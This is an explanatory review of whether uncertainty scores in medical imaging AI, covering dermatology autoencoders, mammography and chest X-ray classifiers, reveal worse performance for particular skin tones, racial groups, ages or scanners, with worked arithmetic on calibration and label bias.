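López-Pérez and colleagues trained new models on the same three mixtures of light and dark skin, but for 1,000 passes through the data rather than 15. When the training data was half light and half dark skin, SLUG correlated strongly with error across images. As they removed the images with the highest SLUG scores, the average error on the rest kept falling. Error and SLUG were both higher on dark skin for every training mixture. The latent standard deviation was again a poor indicator of error.

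The paper's text describes the correlation as strong but gives no coefficient. It is therefore unclear how far the score can be trusted for a single patient, because even a moderate correlation across images can produce different average scores for two groups.

The team then applied the models to images from a different source, *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024). Its 4,901 photographs show 1,653 patients with skin types 3 to 6 from sub-Saharan Africa, a region that has few dermatologists and is poorly represented in existing datasets. According to the paper, the photographs resemble those that patients send in for remote consultations and cover the most common childhood skin conditions: eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo. On these images, the redrawing error rose as skin got darker, and SLUG rose with it.

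PASSION is the more convincing of the two tests because none of its images came from the atlases that supplied the training data. It also allows a comparison of four skin types within one collection. However, it has about three images per patient, so its 4,901 images provide less evidence than the same number from different patients would.

### Why was dark skin harder to redraw?

López-Pérez and colleagues present SLUG as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which should be higher on dark skin if the models had seen too little of it. Both SLUG and error were higher there, even for models trained only on dark skin. A shortage of dark-skin images relative to light ones can't explain that, so something about the images themselves must matter too.

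The larger errors on dark skin could come from differences in the diseases shown. In *Are generative models fair?*, the light-skin examples show clearly outlined lesions, whereas the dark-skin examples show diffuse, textured rashes that may be harder for a model to reconstruct. López-Pérez and colleagues compared the diagnoses in the two groups and found them similar when sorted into three or nine broad categories, but substantially different at the level of individual conditions. When they compared errors within each condition, the results were uneven, but errors still tended to be higher on dark skin, even when the training data was split evenly between light and dark skin. Differences in disease probably explain part of the gap, but it is hard to tell how much, because a test set of 500 images has an average of only four or five images for each of Fitzpatrick17k's 114 conditions.

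As another explanation, López-Pérez and colleagues hypothesize that the atlases' compilers may have accepted more varied pictures of dark skin because they had fewer patients to choose from. More varied pictures are harder for a model to learn. The team describes the true causes as an open problem.

Either explanation would change what the rise in SLUG means. A picture full of texture is hard to copy, and its copy may also change more when the weights change slightly. In that case SLUG would partly measure how complicated a picture is, and it would be high for dark skin in these collections because of the diseases and the photography. Comparing SLUG with a crude measure, such as the size of the compressed image file, would test this. If file size predicted the error as well as SLUG does, the link with underrepresentation would look much weaker.

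The two studies' results also differ on training only with dark skin. In *Are generative models fair?*, this training gave the lowest error for dark skin. In the SLUG study, models trained only on dark skin did worse on every skin tone, including dark, than models trained on the half-and-half set. Repeated images may be one reason. The SLUG study used 512 dark test images, which leaves 1,656 for training, so a set of 1,668 must contain some repeats unless it overlaps with the test set. If the team drew with replacement again, the all-dark set had about 1,050 distinct images and the half-and-half set about 1,440. A model that goes through the smaller set 1,000 times could easily start to memorize it. This is a guess, but if it is right, the all-dark models are a poor test of what plentiful data on dark skin can do.

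Uncertainty can also be high where error is low. López-Pérez and colleagues calculated a version of the score for each pixel on images from ISIC, a large collection of close-up lesion images, mostly of light skin. In four examples, uncertainty was high on rulers, ink marks and a patch, even though the model redrew these objects well. Flagging these objects could be useful, because classifiers sometimes learn to associate a ruler with cancer. But a clinic that photographs lesions next to a ruler could also have higher scores than one that doesn't, even if the model's error is the same at both.

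### From redrawing to diagnosis

A hospital can calculate an autoencoder's error directly by comparing each redrawn image with the original, without diagnosis labels. The link between SLUG and this error is good evidence that the score works as intended, but the hospital does not need the score to estimate an error it can already calculate. A substitute for the error would be valuable for a classifier, because checking its answer may require a biopsy result that nobody has.

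The method should transfer to classifiers without much trouble. SLUG extends an earlier score for predictive models, and the extension was needed only because an image has so many output values, while a classifier that chooses between benign and malignant has two.

The SLUG finding may not transfer to classifiers. On Fitzpatrick17k, Groh and colleagues' classifiers did worse on skin unlike their training images, whether it was lighter or darker. The autoencoders in the SLUG study did worse on dark skin regardless of which skin tones they were trained on. If SLUG is high on dark skin because the images are complicated, a similar score could be higher for dark-skinned patients even when a classifier makes most of its mistakes on light-skinned ones.

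The redrawing error also counts every pixel, including shadows, hair and background, whereas a diagnosis may depend on the border of one small lesion. A model can therefore copy an image almost perfectly but lose the detail needed for the diagnosis. It can also copy an image badly and still keep enough information to diagnose it correctly.

The same researcher has continued to work with autoencoders. *Miguel López-Perez's personal webpage* lists a December 2025 presentation of ongoing work on autoencoder uncertainty and its use for fairness in medical imaging.

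### A classifier and unfamiliar images

There seems to be little direct evidence on classifiers. The closest test is of out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising images unlike those in the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on ISIC images but left out two conditions, dermatofibroma (a firm, harmless nodule) and vascular lesions. They then tested whether several scores could tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which were images of the two missing conditions and about 2,600 photographs from SD-198, a collection covering 198 skin diseases, photographed mostly with ordinary cameras and phones.

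One score was the model's largest predicted probability, and another was the same probability after temperature scaling. The team's own method, subset scanning, compares the activity of the network's internal units on an image with their activity on training images and finds the set of units whose activity is most unusual. Some versions also alter the image slightly beforehand.

Kim and colleagues split the unfamiliar images by skin tone and found that the scores detected dark-skin images better than light-skin ones in 13 of 18 comparisons. They suggest that the lack of dark skin in the training data made those images stand out. But 12 of the 18 comparisons rest on only nine or ten dark-skin images. With ten images, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.08, so most of the differences could easily be chance. The other six comparisons use SD-198, with 326 dark-skin images:

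| Score (AUROC for detecting SD-198 images) | Light | Intermediate | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.758 | 0.737 | 0.732 |
| Largest probability after temperature scaling | 0.762 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Subset scanning, last layer | 0.683 | 0.680 | 0.686 |
| Subset scanning, last layer, after temperature scaling | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.509 |
| Subset scanning, first layer, altered image | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
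| Subset scanning, all layers, altered image | 0.893 | 0.920 | 0.923 |

Here uncertainty is higher on dark skin than on light skin in three rows and lower in three. Measured by the largest probability, the score a hospital could most easily get, the classifier was if anything slightly less uncertain on dark skin. Only the two versions of subset scanning that alter the image and include the early layers show a clear rise. Early layers typically respond to simple features such as colour and edges, so these versions may be responding to skin colour rather than to the difficulty of the diagnosis.

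The uncertainty scores may also reflect the type of camera. ISIC images are taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin, and look quite different from phone photographs. Scanning all layers gave the best overall AUROC on SD-198, 0.91. But on the two missing conditions, whose images came from the same collection as the training data, it scored 0.48 and 0.40, worse than guessing. Using the largest probability as the score gave 0.81 and 0.73 on those two conditions.

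The skin-tone groups are themselves uncertain, because Kim and colleagues estimated them from the pixels. Their software finds the healthy skin in each picture and measures its average lightness $L$ and yellowness $b$, which give the individual typology angle:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L - 50}{b}\right) \times \frac{180^\circ}{\pi}$$

An individual typology angle above 41° counts as light skin, and one of 28° or less counts as dark. With a yellow-blue value of $b = 17$, a lightness of 65 gives 41.4°, just inside the light group. If the same patient is photographed in a dimmer room and the lightness falls to 58, the angle drops to 25.2° and the patient counts as dark. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) cautions that angles estimated from dermatoscope images are valid only if they match physical measurements under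 varying conditions. Poor lighting could put a light-skinned patient in the dark group and also raise the uncertainty score.

Even with perfect skin-tone labels, this experiment could not show whether uncertainty follows mistakes. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the classifier diagnosed these images correctly, and it could not have done so for the two missing conditions. They also split only the unfamiliar images by skin tone. A score that flagged every picture of dark skin would do very well on such a test, but it would be useless to a dark-skinned patient with an ordinary mole. *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection* (2021) warns that developers should evaluate these detectors on more diverse skin before clinical use. Two of Kim's co-authors, Celia Cintas and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, returned to the question with Assala Benmalek in *Impact of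 Skin Tone Diversity on Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods in Dermatology* (2024).

Some detectors work better than the largest probability, but they need examples of what they should detect. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) describes a classifier for 26 common skin conditions that also had to recognise cases of rarer ones. Using the largest probability as the score gave an AUROC of 0.72. Adding 1,111 training cases from 68 other rare conditions, labelled as rare, raised it to 0.79, and an ensemble of five varied networks reached 0.83. With only 17 of the rare conditions in training, the AUROC was 0.73, barely better than with the largest probability. Doing the same for skin tone would require a varied set of dark-skin images, which a developer could use to train the classifier itself.

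Researchers could test this directly with the existing images in DDI, which has biopsy results and skin types for every image. The DeepDerm classifier missed most of the cancers on dark skin. Researchers could compute DeepDerm's uncertainty score for every image and check whether scores were higher on dark skin overall, and whether they were higher for the missed cancers than for the dark-skin images that the model got right. If the missed cancers had low scores, DeepDerm's uncertainty would not help detect its worse performance on dark skin, however well SLUG works for autoencoders.

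## Do diagnostic classifiers show more uncertainty for the racial groups they serve worse?

Diagnostic classifiers sometimes show more uncertainty for the racial groups they serve worse, but this depends on the uncertainty score, and the differences between groups are small. The most direct evidence comes from a mammography study by Lu and colleagues, who measured performance and uncertainty for the same five racial groups. Their classifier did worst on Hispanic patients. Predictive variance was higher for Hispanic than for White patients, but the simplest score, one minus the largest predicted probability, was about the same for both.

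### Breast density in five racial groups

This classifier grades breast density in four categories, from entirely fatty to extremely dense. It doesn't detect cancer, but density matters because dense tissue can hide tumours. The 108,190 mammograms came from a screening trial at 33 clinical sites. A radiologist's rating counts as the correct answer for each, so "error" here means disagreement with a radiologist. Lu and colleagues set aside 38,936 images for testing, trained the same network five times with different random seeds, and averaged the dropout predictions over each patient's images.

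Their performance measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement between classifier and radiologist, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The team used a linearly weighted version, which gives partial credit for near misses. With four categories, a rating one category off earns two thirds of the credit.

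| Group | Share of data | Kappa | One minus largest probability | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.7% | 0.647 ± 0.015 | 0.287 ± 0.004 | 0.0035 ± 0.0002 |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.641 ± 0.019 | 0.292 ± 0.004 | 0.0039 ± 0.0003 |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 0.573 ± 0.020 | 0.285 ± 0.007 | 0.0043 ± 0.0004 |
| Asian | 1.8% | 0.627 ± 0.042 | 0.296 ± 0.006 | 0.0035 ± 0.0002 |
| Other | 0.7% | 0.625 ± 0.031 | 0.286 ± 0.007 | 0.0037 ± 0.0001 |

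Variance was 23% higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients, but predictive entropy was barely higher (0.175 against 0.172). Asian patients also had a somewhat lower kappa than White patients. Their variance was no higher, but their entropy and one minus the largest probability were the highest of any group. These mixed results fit the lack of a significant overall relationship between race and uncertainty.

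These three scores can disagree because only variance depends on how much the dropout runs differ. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026) found that these differences help slightly in detecting errors on chest X-rays. The distance of the model's output from 0.5 had an AUROC of 0.74, and adding the spread of 30 dropout runs raised this to 0.77.

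The classifier also may not have made more mistakes on Hispanic patients, because kappa depends on how patients are distributed across the density categories. If weighted agreement with the radiologists were 0.88 in two groups, but chance agreement were 0.66 in one and 0.72 in the other, where more patients share the same density, the kappas would be 0.647 and 0.571. These are almost exactly the values for White and Hispanic patients. Lu and colleagues don't give breast density by race, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from this effect. If all of it does, a good uncertainty score should be equal for the two groups.

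### The rarest scanners

The contrast between scores is sharper for scanner types.

| Scanner | Share of data | Kappa | One minus largest probability | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senograph | 55.8% | 0.658 | 0.280 | 0.0034 |
| Senoscan | 36.4% | 0.641 | 0.304 | 0.0037 |
| ADS | 5.4% | 0.599 | 0.272 | 0.0032 |
| Other | 2.5% | 0.551 | 0.270 | 0.0059 |

The classifier had its lowest kappa and by far its highest variance on the rarest scanners. One minus the largest probability was lowest on those scanners, so a hospital monitoring that score would have worried least about the images the classifier graded worst. But variance would have failed on the ADS scanners, which had the second-lowest kappa and the lowest variance.

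Scanner differences could also account for some of the racial difference in variance, if clinics with unusual scanners had more Hispanic patients. To explain all of it, those clinics would need to have scanned about a third of the Hispanic patients on the rarest machines. That seems like a lot, though it is possible given the group sizes. Comparing racial groups within each scanner type would show how much of the difference is due to scanners.

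### Removing the most uncertain cases

Lu and colleagues also imitated referral and recalculated kappa on the remaining cases. To see what this did to the gaps, they compared every pair of groups. At a given rejection level $r$, the disparity is

$$D(r) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{A < A'} \left|\kappa_A(r) - \kappa_{A'}(r)\right|$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs, which is ten for five racial groups. Their summary measure is the average of $D$ over several rejection levels. (Their printed formula adds up the pairs without dividing by $M$, but their results only make sense as averages. The racial kappas above have pairwise differences that add up to 0.328 and average 0.033, and the published values start at about 0.04.)

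Every pair of groups counts equally, so the "other" racial group has as much influence as White patients, even though there are over a hundred times as many White patients. The four pairs that include Hispanic patients make up about three quarters of the racial total.

| Score used for rejection | Racial disparity, 1% rejected | Racial disparity, 25% rejected | Scanner disparity, 1% rejected | Scanner disparity, 25% rejected |
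|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus largest probability | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Predictive variance | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Bhattacharyya coefficient | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.078 |

(The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much the probabilities of the two leading answers overlap across the dropout runs.)

Rejecting 25% of cases raised overall kappa from 0.646 to 0.682, but racial disparity grew under every score. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) counts uncertainty estimates as fairer if the gap between groups shrinks as uncertain cases are removed. By that standard, all four scores failed on race, and only variance succeeded on scanners. Variance probably succeeded because it was so high for the rarest scanners that rejection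 removed many of their worst-graded images.

Chance would produce some of the growth in racial disparity. Rejecting cases makes the groups smaller and their kappas noisier, and noise tends to increase the measured disparity because the formula ignores the direction of each difference. But losing a quarter of the cases increases the noise by only about 15%, and disparity rose by 44% when the uncertainty score was one minus the largest probability. When the score was variance, disparity rose by 27%, or 0.010. That increase is much less certain because the disparity had a standard deviation of 0.008 at both rejection levels.

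The disparity formula needs each patient's race and a radiologist's rating of each case, so an auditor without labels can't use it.

### Small groups and a choice of four scores

If the test set had the same racial mix as the whole dataset, it contained about 290 Hispanic patients, 140 Asian patients and 55 in the "other" group. The ± values in the first table cover only the variation between the five training runs, which all used the same test patients, so the true uncertainty is larger. A rough calculation for 290 patients gives a standard error of about 0.03 for kappa. The Hispanic gap of 0.074 is therefore probably real, though it could easily be half that size, and the Asian gap of 0.020 could be due to chance.

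The variance ranges overlap for Black and White patients but not for Hispanic (0.0039–0.0047) and White (0.0033–0.0037) patients. So the evidence that variance differs by race comes only from the Hispanic group, which has a few hundred people.

Another problem is that Lu and colleagues singled out variance after seeing the results. They conclude that it kept disparity lowest, but they compared four scores, and one of them had to come out best. Even if none of the scores were related to performance, each could be higher for the worst-served group half the time by chance. If they varied independently, at least one would be higher 15 times out of 16. The real scores come from the same runs, so the chance is lower, but it's still high. For a convincing test, researchers would need to choose variance in advance and try it on new patients.

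Results from other kinds of images give little reason to expect variance to perform best again. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods on more than 242,000 retinal photographs covering three diseases and found that no method was best throughout. For one glaucoma model, the area under the curve of error against coverage (smaller is better) was 0.078 with one minus the largest probability and 0.106 with the spread between ensemble members. A third score, based on how much the prediction changed when they altered the image, gave 0.042. But averaging predictions over altered images reduced another model's AUROC for macular degeneration from 0.883 to 0.810.

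### Two more mammography models

Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) came closest to a second test of variance in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*. They used the standard deviation of dropout predictions, the square root of the variance. Their first model was trained on 217,672 mammograms from EMBED, an Emory University collection with nearly equal numbers of images from Black and White patients. The model predicts whether radiologists rated an image as suspicious or worse.

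Mean uncertainty was about 0.064 for Black patients and 0.062 for White patients, a difference of 4%. The false positive rate differed far more, at about 0.39% for Black patients and 0.18% for White patients. A significantly smaller share of positive calls were correct for Black patients, even though suspicious findings were more common among them, which would normally raise that share. AUROC did not differ significantly by race. Kundu and colleagues call the variation in uncertainty across all their groups nominal.

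A mean uncertainty score could hardly have revealed this gap. The extra false positives were about 2 per 1,000 healthy images. Even if each had the highest possible standard deviation, 0.5, they would raise the group's mean by only 0.001. The observed difference of about 0.0025 must come mostly from other images, so it isn't good evidence that the model was more uncertain about the false positives. In screening, nearly everyone is healthy and the model is nearly always right, so mean uncertainty mostly measures how the model handles easy cases.

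Breast density gives a clearer example of a mismatch, because in two datasets uncertainty was lower in the density group where the model missed more. In EMBED, mean uncertainty rose from 0.051 for the fattiest breasts to 0.079 for the densest, but the model caught a significantly larger share of the suspicious images in the densest group. Kundu and colleagues also tested a competition-winning cancer detector on 54,706 mammograms from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Of the four density groups, the densest breasts had both the lowest sensitivity (0.42) and the lowest uncertainty (0.0113), though the sensitivity estimate is imprecise because only 25 images in that group showed cancer.

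The same detector's uncertainty tracked error well across age groups, rising steadily from 0.0086 for patients under 40 to 0.0264 for those 80 or over, while the overall error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.3%. Sensitivity was higher in the oldest group (0.58) than among patients in their forties (0.51), so the higher error rate does not mean that the model missed a larger share of cancers in old patients. Cancer was about five times as common in the oldest group, so there were more cancers to miss, and false positives were also more frequent.

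Uncertainty was also higher at the RSNA site with lower sensitivity. Uncertainty there was 0.0155, against 0.0106 at the other site, and sensitivity was 0.47, against 0.61. A hospital group that monitored uncertainty by site would have had good reason to investigate, and might have found that the age difference between the sites' patients was part of the explanation. RSNA has no record of race, so nobody can repeat the racial comparison on it.

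### Chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin lesions

In chest X-ray models, the size of the racial gap depends heavily on the performance measure. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) covers 117 models. No model had a significant racial difference in AUROC at one of the two hospitals with data on race, or in sensitivity at either hospital. But when patients were compared within hospitals, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 114 of the 117 models. Uncertainty could therefore track the racial gap on one measure but not on another.

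Another way to compare groups is to measure how well the uncertainty score detects errors in each. *SpatialUQ* (2026) reports this for a score based on spatial consistency, using 25,596 chest X-rays. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.784 for both women and men. With a DenseNet classifier, it fell from 0.820 for patients under 40 to 0.751 for those aged 60 to 80. With an EfficientNet classifier on the same X-rays, it rose from 0.772 to 0.794 between those age groups. A hospital that tested the score on only one of these classifiers would therefore have been wrong to assume the same age trend for the other.

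Higher uncertainty in a disadvantaged group may also not reflect more errors. In *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI*, Anthonio, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 patients and found a 15.3% uncertainty gap between types of facility, with rural patients highest. They present this gap as a signal of inequity, but the model was slightly more accurate for rural patients (85.5%) than for those at major hospitals (82.6%). The simulation left out medical images for 45% of rural patients and 10% of major-hospital patients, and the model was built to become less certain when an image is missing. The uncertainty score therefore detected missing images, which could be useful, but it did not show which patients got more wrong answers.

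Several recent studies measure uncertainty with conformal prediction, in which a less certain model gives a larger set of possible answers. The differences by sex are inconsistent. In *Generating crossmodal gene expression from cancer histopathology improves multimodal AI predictions* (2025), uncertainty about tumour grade was higher for men in both a brain cancer and a kidney cancer collection, but uncertainty about survival risk was higher for women in the brain collection and for men in the kidney collection. If the model were generally weaker on one sex, the difference would be unlikely to reverse like this. For skin and oral lesions, *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports, without confidence intervals, that the sets contained the correct answer at fairly stable rates across groups but varied in size.

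Comparing ethnic groups through separate datasets is also difficult because the datasets differ in other ways. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) tested skin-lesion classifiers on ISIC 2019, whose patients are mostly White, and on a Korean hospital's collection. Most ISIC images got sets of one or two possible diagnoses, while most images in the Korean collection got several. But the ISIC classifier chose among 8 diagnoses and the Korean one among 12, and more options usually mean larger sets. The images also came from different hospitals and cameras. The difference in set size therefore can't be attributed to ethnicity.

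Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, compared racial groups within the same datasets, using software that distinguishes two types of lung cancer on tissue slides. After they changed the model to measure uncertainty better and ignore uninformative parts of the slide, the largest accuracy gap between racial groups shrank by 38% in one dataset and 78% in another. The largest gap in mean set size shrank by 42% and 27%, respectively. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that uncertainty follows racial differences in performance. However, the dataset with the larger improvement in accuracy had the smaller improvement in set size. Each figure also compares whichever two groups were furthest apart, so the group with the largest sets may not be the one with the lowest accuracy.

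## How can a model be confidently wrong about one group?

A model can be equally confident about two groups of patients and still make more mistakes on one of them. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) calls a wrong prediction with high confidence a silent failure, and none of the common confidence scores in its benchmark reliably prevented such failures on biomedical images. If most silent failures occur in one group, an uncertainty score can completely miss the difference in error rates.

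### The arithmetic of a hidden gap

If overconfidence can also be negative, for a model that is right more often than its confidence implies, then accuracy always equals mean confidence minus overconfidence. Writing this out for groups A and B and subtracting gives

$$\text{acc}_A - \text{acc}_B = (\text{conf}_A - \text{conf}_B) - (\text{over}_A - \text{over}_B)$$

The left side is the gap an auditor wants to know. An auditor who knows each patient's group can compute the confidence gap without diagnoses, but needs diagnoses to compute the overconfidence gap.

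Suppose a model's mean confidence is 0.90 in both groups, but its accuracy is 90% in group A and 75% in group B. Overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, is then 0 in A and 0.15 in B. The accuracy gap equals the confidence gap minus the difference in overconfidence, so it is 0 − (0 − 0.15) = 0.15. The simplest uncertainty score, one minus the largest predicted probability, averages 0.10 in both groups despite this 15-point gap in accuracy.

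Checking calibration on all patients together would hardly reveal group B's overconfidence. If group B makes up 10% of patients, overall accuracy is 88.5% and overall overconfidence is only 0.015. *Mitigating Calibration Bias Without Fixed Attribute Grouping for Improved Fairness* (Shui, Szeto and colleagues, 2023) addresses models that are well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for a subpopulation.

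Poor calibration can hide an accuracy gap between groups only if the model is more overconfident in one group than in the other. Suppose mean confidence is 0.95 in one group and 0.80 in the other, and the accuracies are still 0.90 and 0.75. The model is overconfident by 0.05 in both groups, so the confidence gap and the accuracy gap are both 0.15.

### Calibration by group

Such a difference could easily arise because developers usually fit one confidence correction to all their validation images together. If 95% of those images show light skin, the correction will suit light skin, regardless of its effect on the other 5%.

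Differences in calibration between groups are hard to measure when one group is much smaller than the other. *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis* (Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) used PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of 2,298 photographs of skin lesions. Specialists had recorded the skin type for 1,494 of them during appointments, and light-skinned cases outnumbered dark-skinned ones by about 20 to 1. The team trained a network 25 times, with different splits of the data, to tell malignant from benign lesions. AUROC did not differ significantly between light and dark skin. Several calibration measures, including the expected calibration error, looked worse on dark skin, but the difference disappeared when the team cut the light-skin test group down to the size of the dark-skin group.

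The expected calibration error averages absolute differences, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling out. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every prediction in a bin a confidence of 0.8, the accuracy in that bin will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.02 when it holds 200 images and by about 0.10 when it holds 10. The smaller group therefore looks worse calibrated even though the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

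A difference can also disappear because the smaller sample is too noisy to show it. To separate the two explanations, Ricci Lara and colleagues simulated a million predictions whose true calibration they knew. The calibration error of a perfectly calibrated model rose as the test set shrank, while test set size affected a badly calibrated model's error much less. For small groups, they suggest other measures that sample size had little effect on, such as how much the Brier score (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome) improves when a fitted curve recalibrates the outputs.

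So their skin-lesion result is not evidence of a real calibration gap, or good evidence against one. Each test set probably held about 14 images of dark skin. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 11 points, so even the 15-point gap in the example above could go unnoticed. Chest CT has the same problem. According to *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), minority groups defined by sex and age often have only a few dozen test images each, and the confidence intervals are wider than the bias the audit is meant to detect.

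The evidence for age is better. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, tested ADAE, the winner of a 2020 melanoma-detection contest, on 10,982 images from the contest and 603 from a New York cancer centre. They trained a second set of models to predict where ADAE's estimated risk would be too high or too low, using age, sex, body site, hospital and ADAE's own internal features, without choosing groups in advance. They then checked those predictions on other images. ADAE was miscalibrated in both directions on both datasets, and apart from the estimated risk itself, age contributed most to these predictions. An AUROC audit would not have revealed this on the contest images, where AUROC was 0.942 for patients under 50 and 0.951 for the rest.

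However, the test checks for any miscalibration at all, so with thousands of images even a trivial amount can be statistically significant. A model can also overestimate risk without being overconfident. If it gives lesions a 0.3 risk of melanoma when the true risk is 0.1, it is 70% confident in "benign" but right 90% of the time. The New York images include 22 lesions on type 4 skin, three of them melanomas, and none on types 5 or 6, so the study can't settle the question for dark skin.

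ADAE is itself an ensemble, with 90 sets of weights, so averaging many networks does not guarantee good calibration for every group. Ensembles can also widen the gaps between groups. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared single networks with ensembles of ten. In predicting age from face photographs, the ensemble's accuracy was 2.2 points higher, but the difference in sensitivity between men and women also grew by 1.7 points. On chest X-rays, AUROC rose by only 0.005 and the racial gaps changed by 0.002 or less. The paper attributes the uneven benefit to differences between groups in how much predictions vary from one network to another.

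Recalibration with a single curve wouldn't reveal the gap in the example either. If the two groups' confidences have the same distribution, they will still share one after the correction. A separate curve for each group would work, but fitting these curves requires both diagnosis and demographic labels.

Newer types of model have the same problem. *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness* (Shen, Szeto and colleagues, 2025) studies calibration gaps between demographic groups in language models that classify medical images after seeing a few examples.

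### Training labels that are wrong for one group

All these tests treat the recorded diagnosis as correct, but doctors might often have missed a disease in one group and recorded those images as healthy. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this could happen. For example, a less experienced radiologist might work at a hospital that mainly serves one population, or the software that extracts diagnoses from written reports might handle some languages badly. *MEDFAIR* (2023) cites a finding that label errors in CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection, are much more common in some groups than in others.

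What a model learns from such labels depends on whether it can recognise the group from the image. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, start from the law of total probability. For an image $x$ and groups $a$,

$$P_{\text{train}}(\text{disease} \mid x) = \sum_a P_{\text{train}}(\text{disease} \mid x, a)\; P_{\text{train}}(a \mid x)$$

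The model can learn a separate rule for each group if the image identifies the patient's group, because only one term of the sum then remains. If the image contains no information about the group, the model applies the same blend of rules to everyone.

For example, suppose group B makes up 20% of patients, and a quarter of its diseased images are labelled "healthy". For an obviously diseased image, a model that can tell the groups apart learns to predict disease with probability 1.00 for group A and 0.75 for group B. A model that can't tell them apart learns 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95 for both, which is nearly harmless.

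With recognisable groups, the damage depends on how many labels are wrong:

| Share of B's diseased images labelled healthy | Learned probability of disease | Model's answer | One minus largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | Diseased | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | Diseased | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.40 | Healthy (wrong) | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.10 | Healthy (wrong) | 0.10 |

Mild label bias makes the model less certain about group B but leaves its answers correct, while severe label bias makes it wrong and fairly certain. An auditor watching the score would therefore see less cause for alarm when 90% of group B's cases are missed in the labels than when 25% are. Severe bias could affect some of the group's cases even if the overall share of wrong labels were modest, because doctors are unlikely to miss cases at random. If they caught nearly all the obvious cases in group B but missed 90% of the subtle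 ones, the last row would apply to those cases.

An ensemble would not reveal the problem, since its members share the mislabelled records, and more images labelled in the same way would only make them agree more closely on 0.10. Jiménez and colleagues explain this with the standard decomposition of expected error. For a true probability of disease $p$ and a model's estimate $\hat p$, which averages $\bar p$ over possible training sets and random starts, the expected squared error is

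$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat p)^2\right] = \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(p-\bar p)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p-\bar p)^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose a patient certainly has the disease and every network in an ensemble predicts a probability of 0.10. The squared error is 0.81, and all of it is bias because the noise and variance are both 0. The ensemble's spread can only estimate the variance, and measuring the bias would require knowing the true probability of disease, $p$.

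*Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes their conclusion that epistemic estimates are fundamentally incomplete. It argues that such estimates can be trusted locally if the model is "epistemically calibrated". But it also proves that such a model cannot encode bias in its spread, so the two papers agree on the point that matters to an auditor.

### How recognisable are the groups?

Jones and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's group from the image. The networks' AUROC was 0.64 for sex from retinal photographs and 0.89 for lighter against darker skin (types 1–3 and 4–6) in Fitzpatrick17k. For White against non-White patients on chest X-rays, it was 0.94 in one collection and 0.95 in another. Race was easier to recognise on X-rays than skin tone was in photographs, probably in part because the skin types in Fitzpatrick17k are rough guesses.

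They then switched the labels of a random 25% of the diseased images in one group to healthy. For each of eleven combinations of dataset and group, they trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on the original labels. Where the AUROC for recognising the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy the more recognisable it was, while the other group was mostly unharmed. Race on chest X-rays is above 0.9, and skin tone in Fitzpatrick17k is just below it. But 0.9 is not a natural boundary, and the smallest dataset in the study was below it, so the study could have missed a real effect there.

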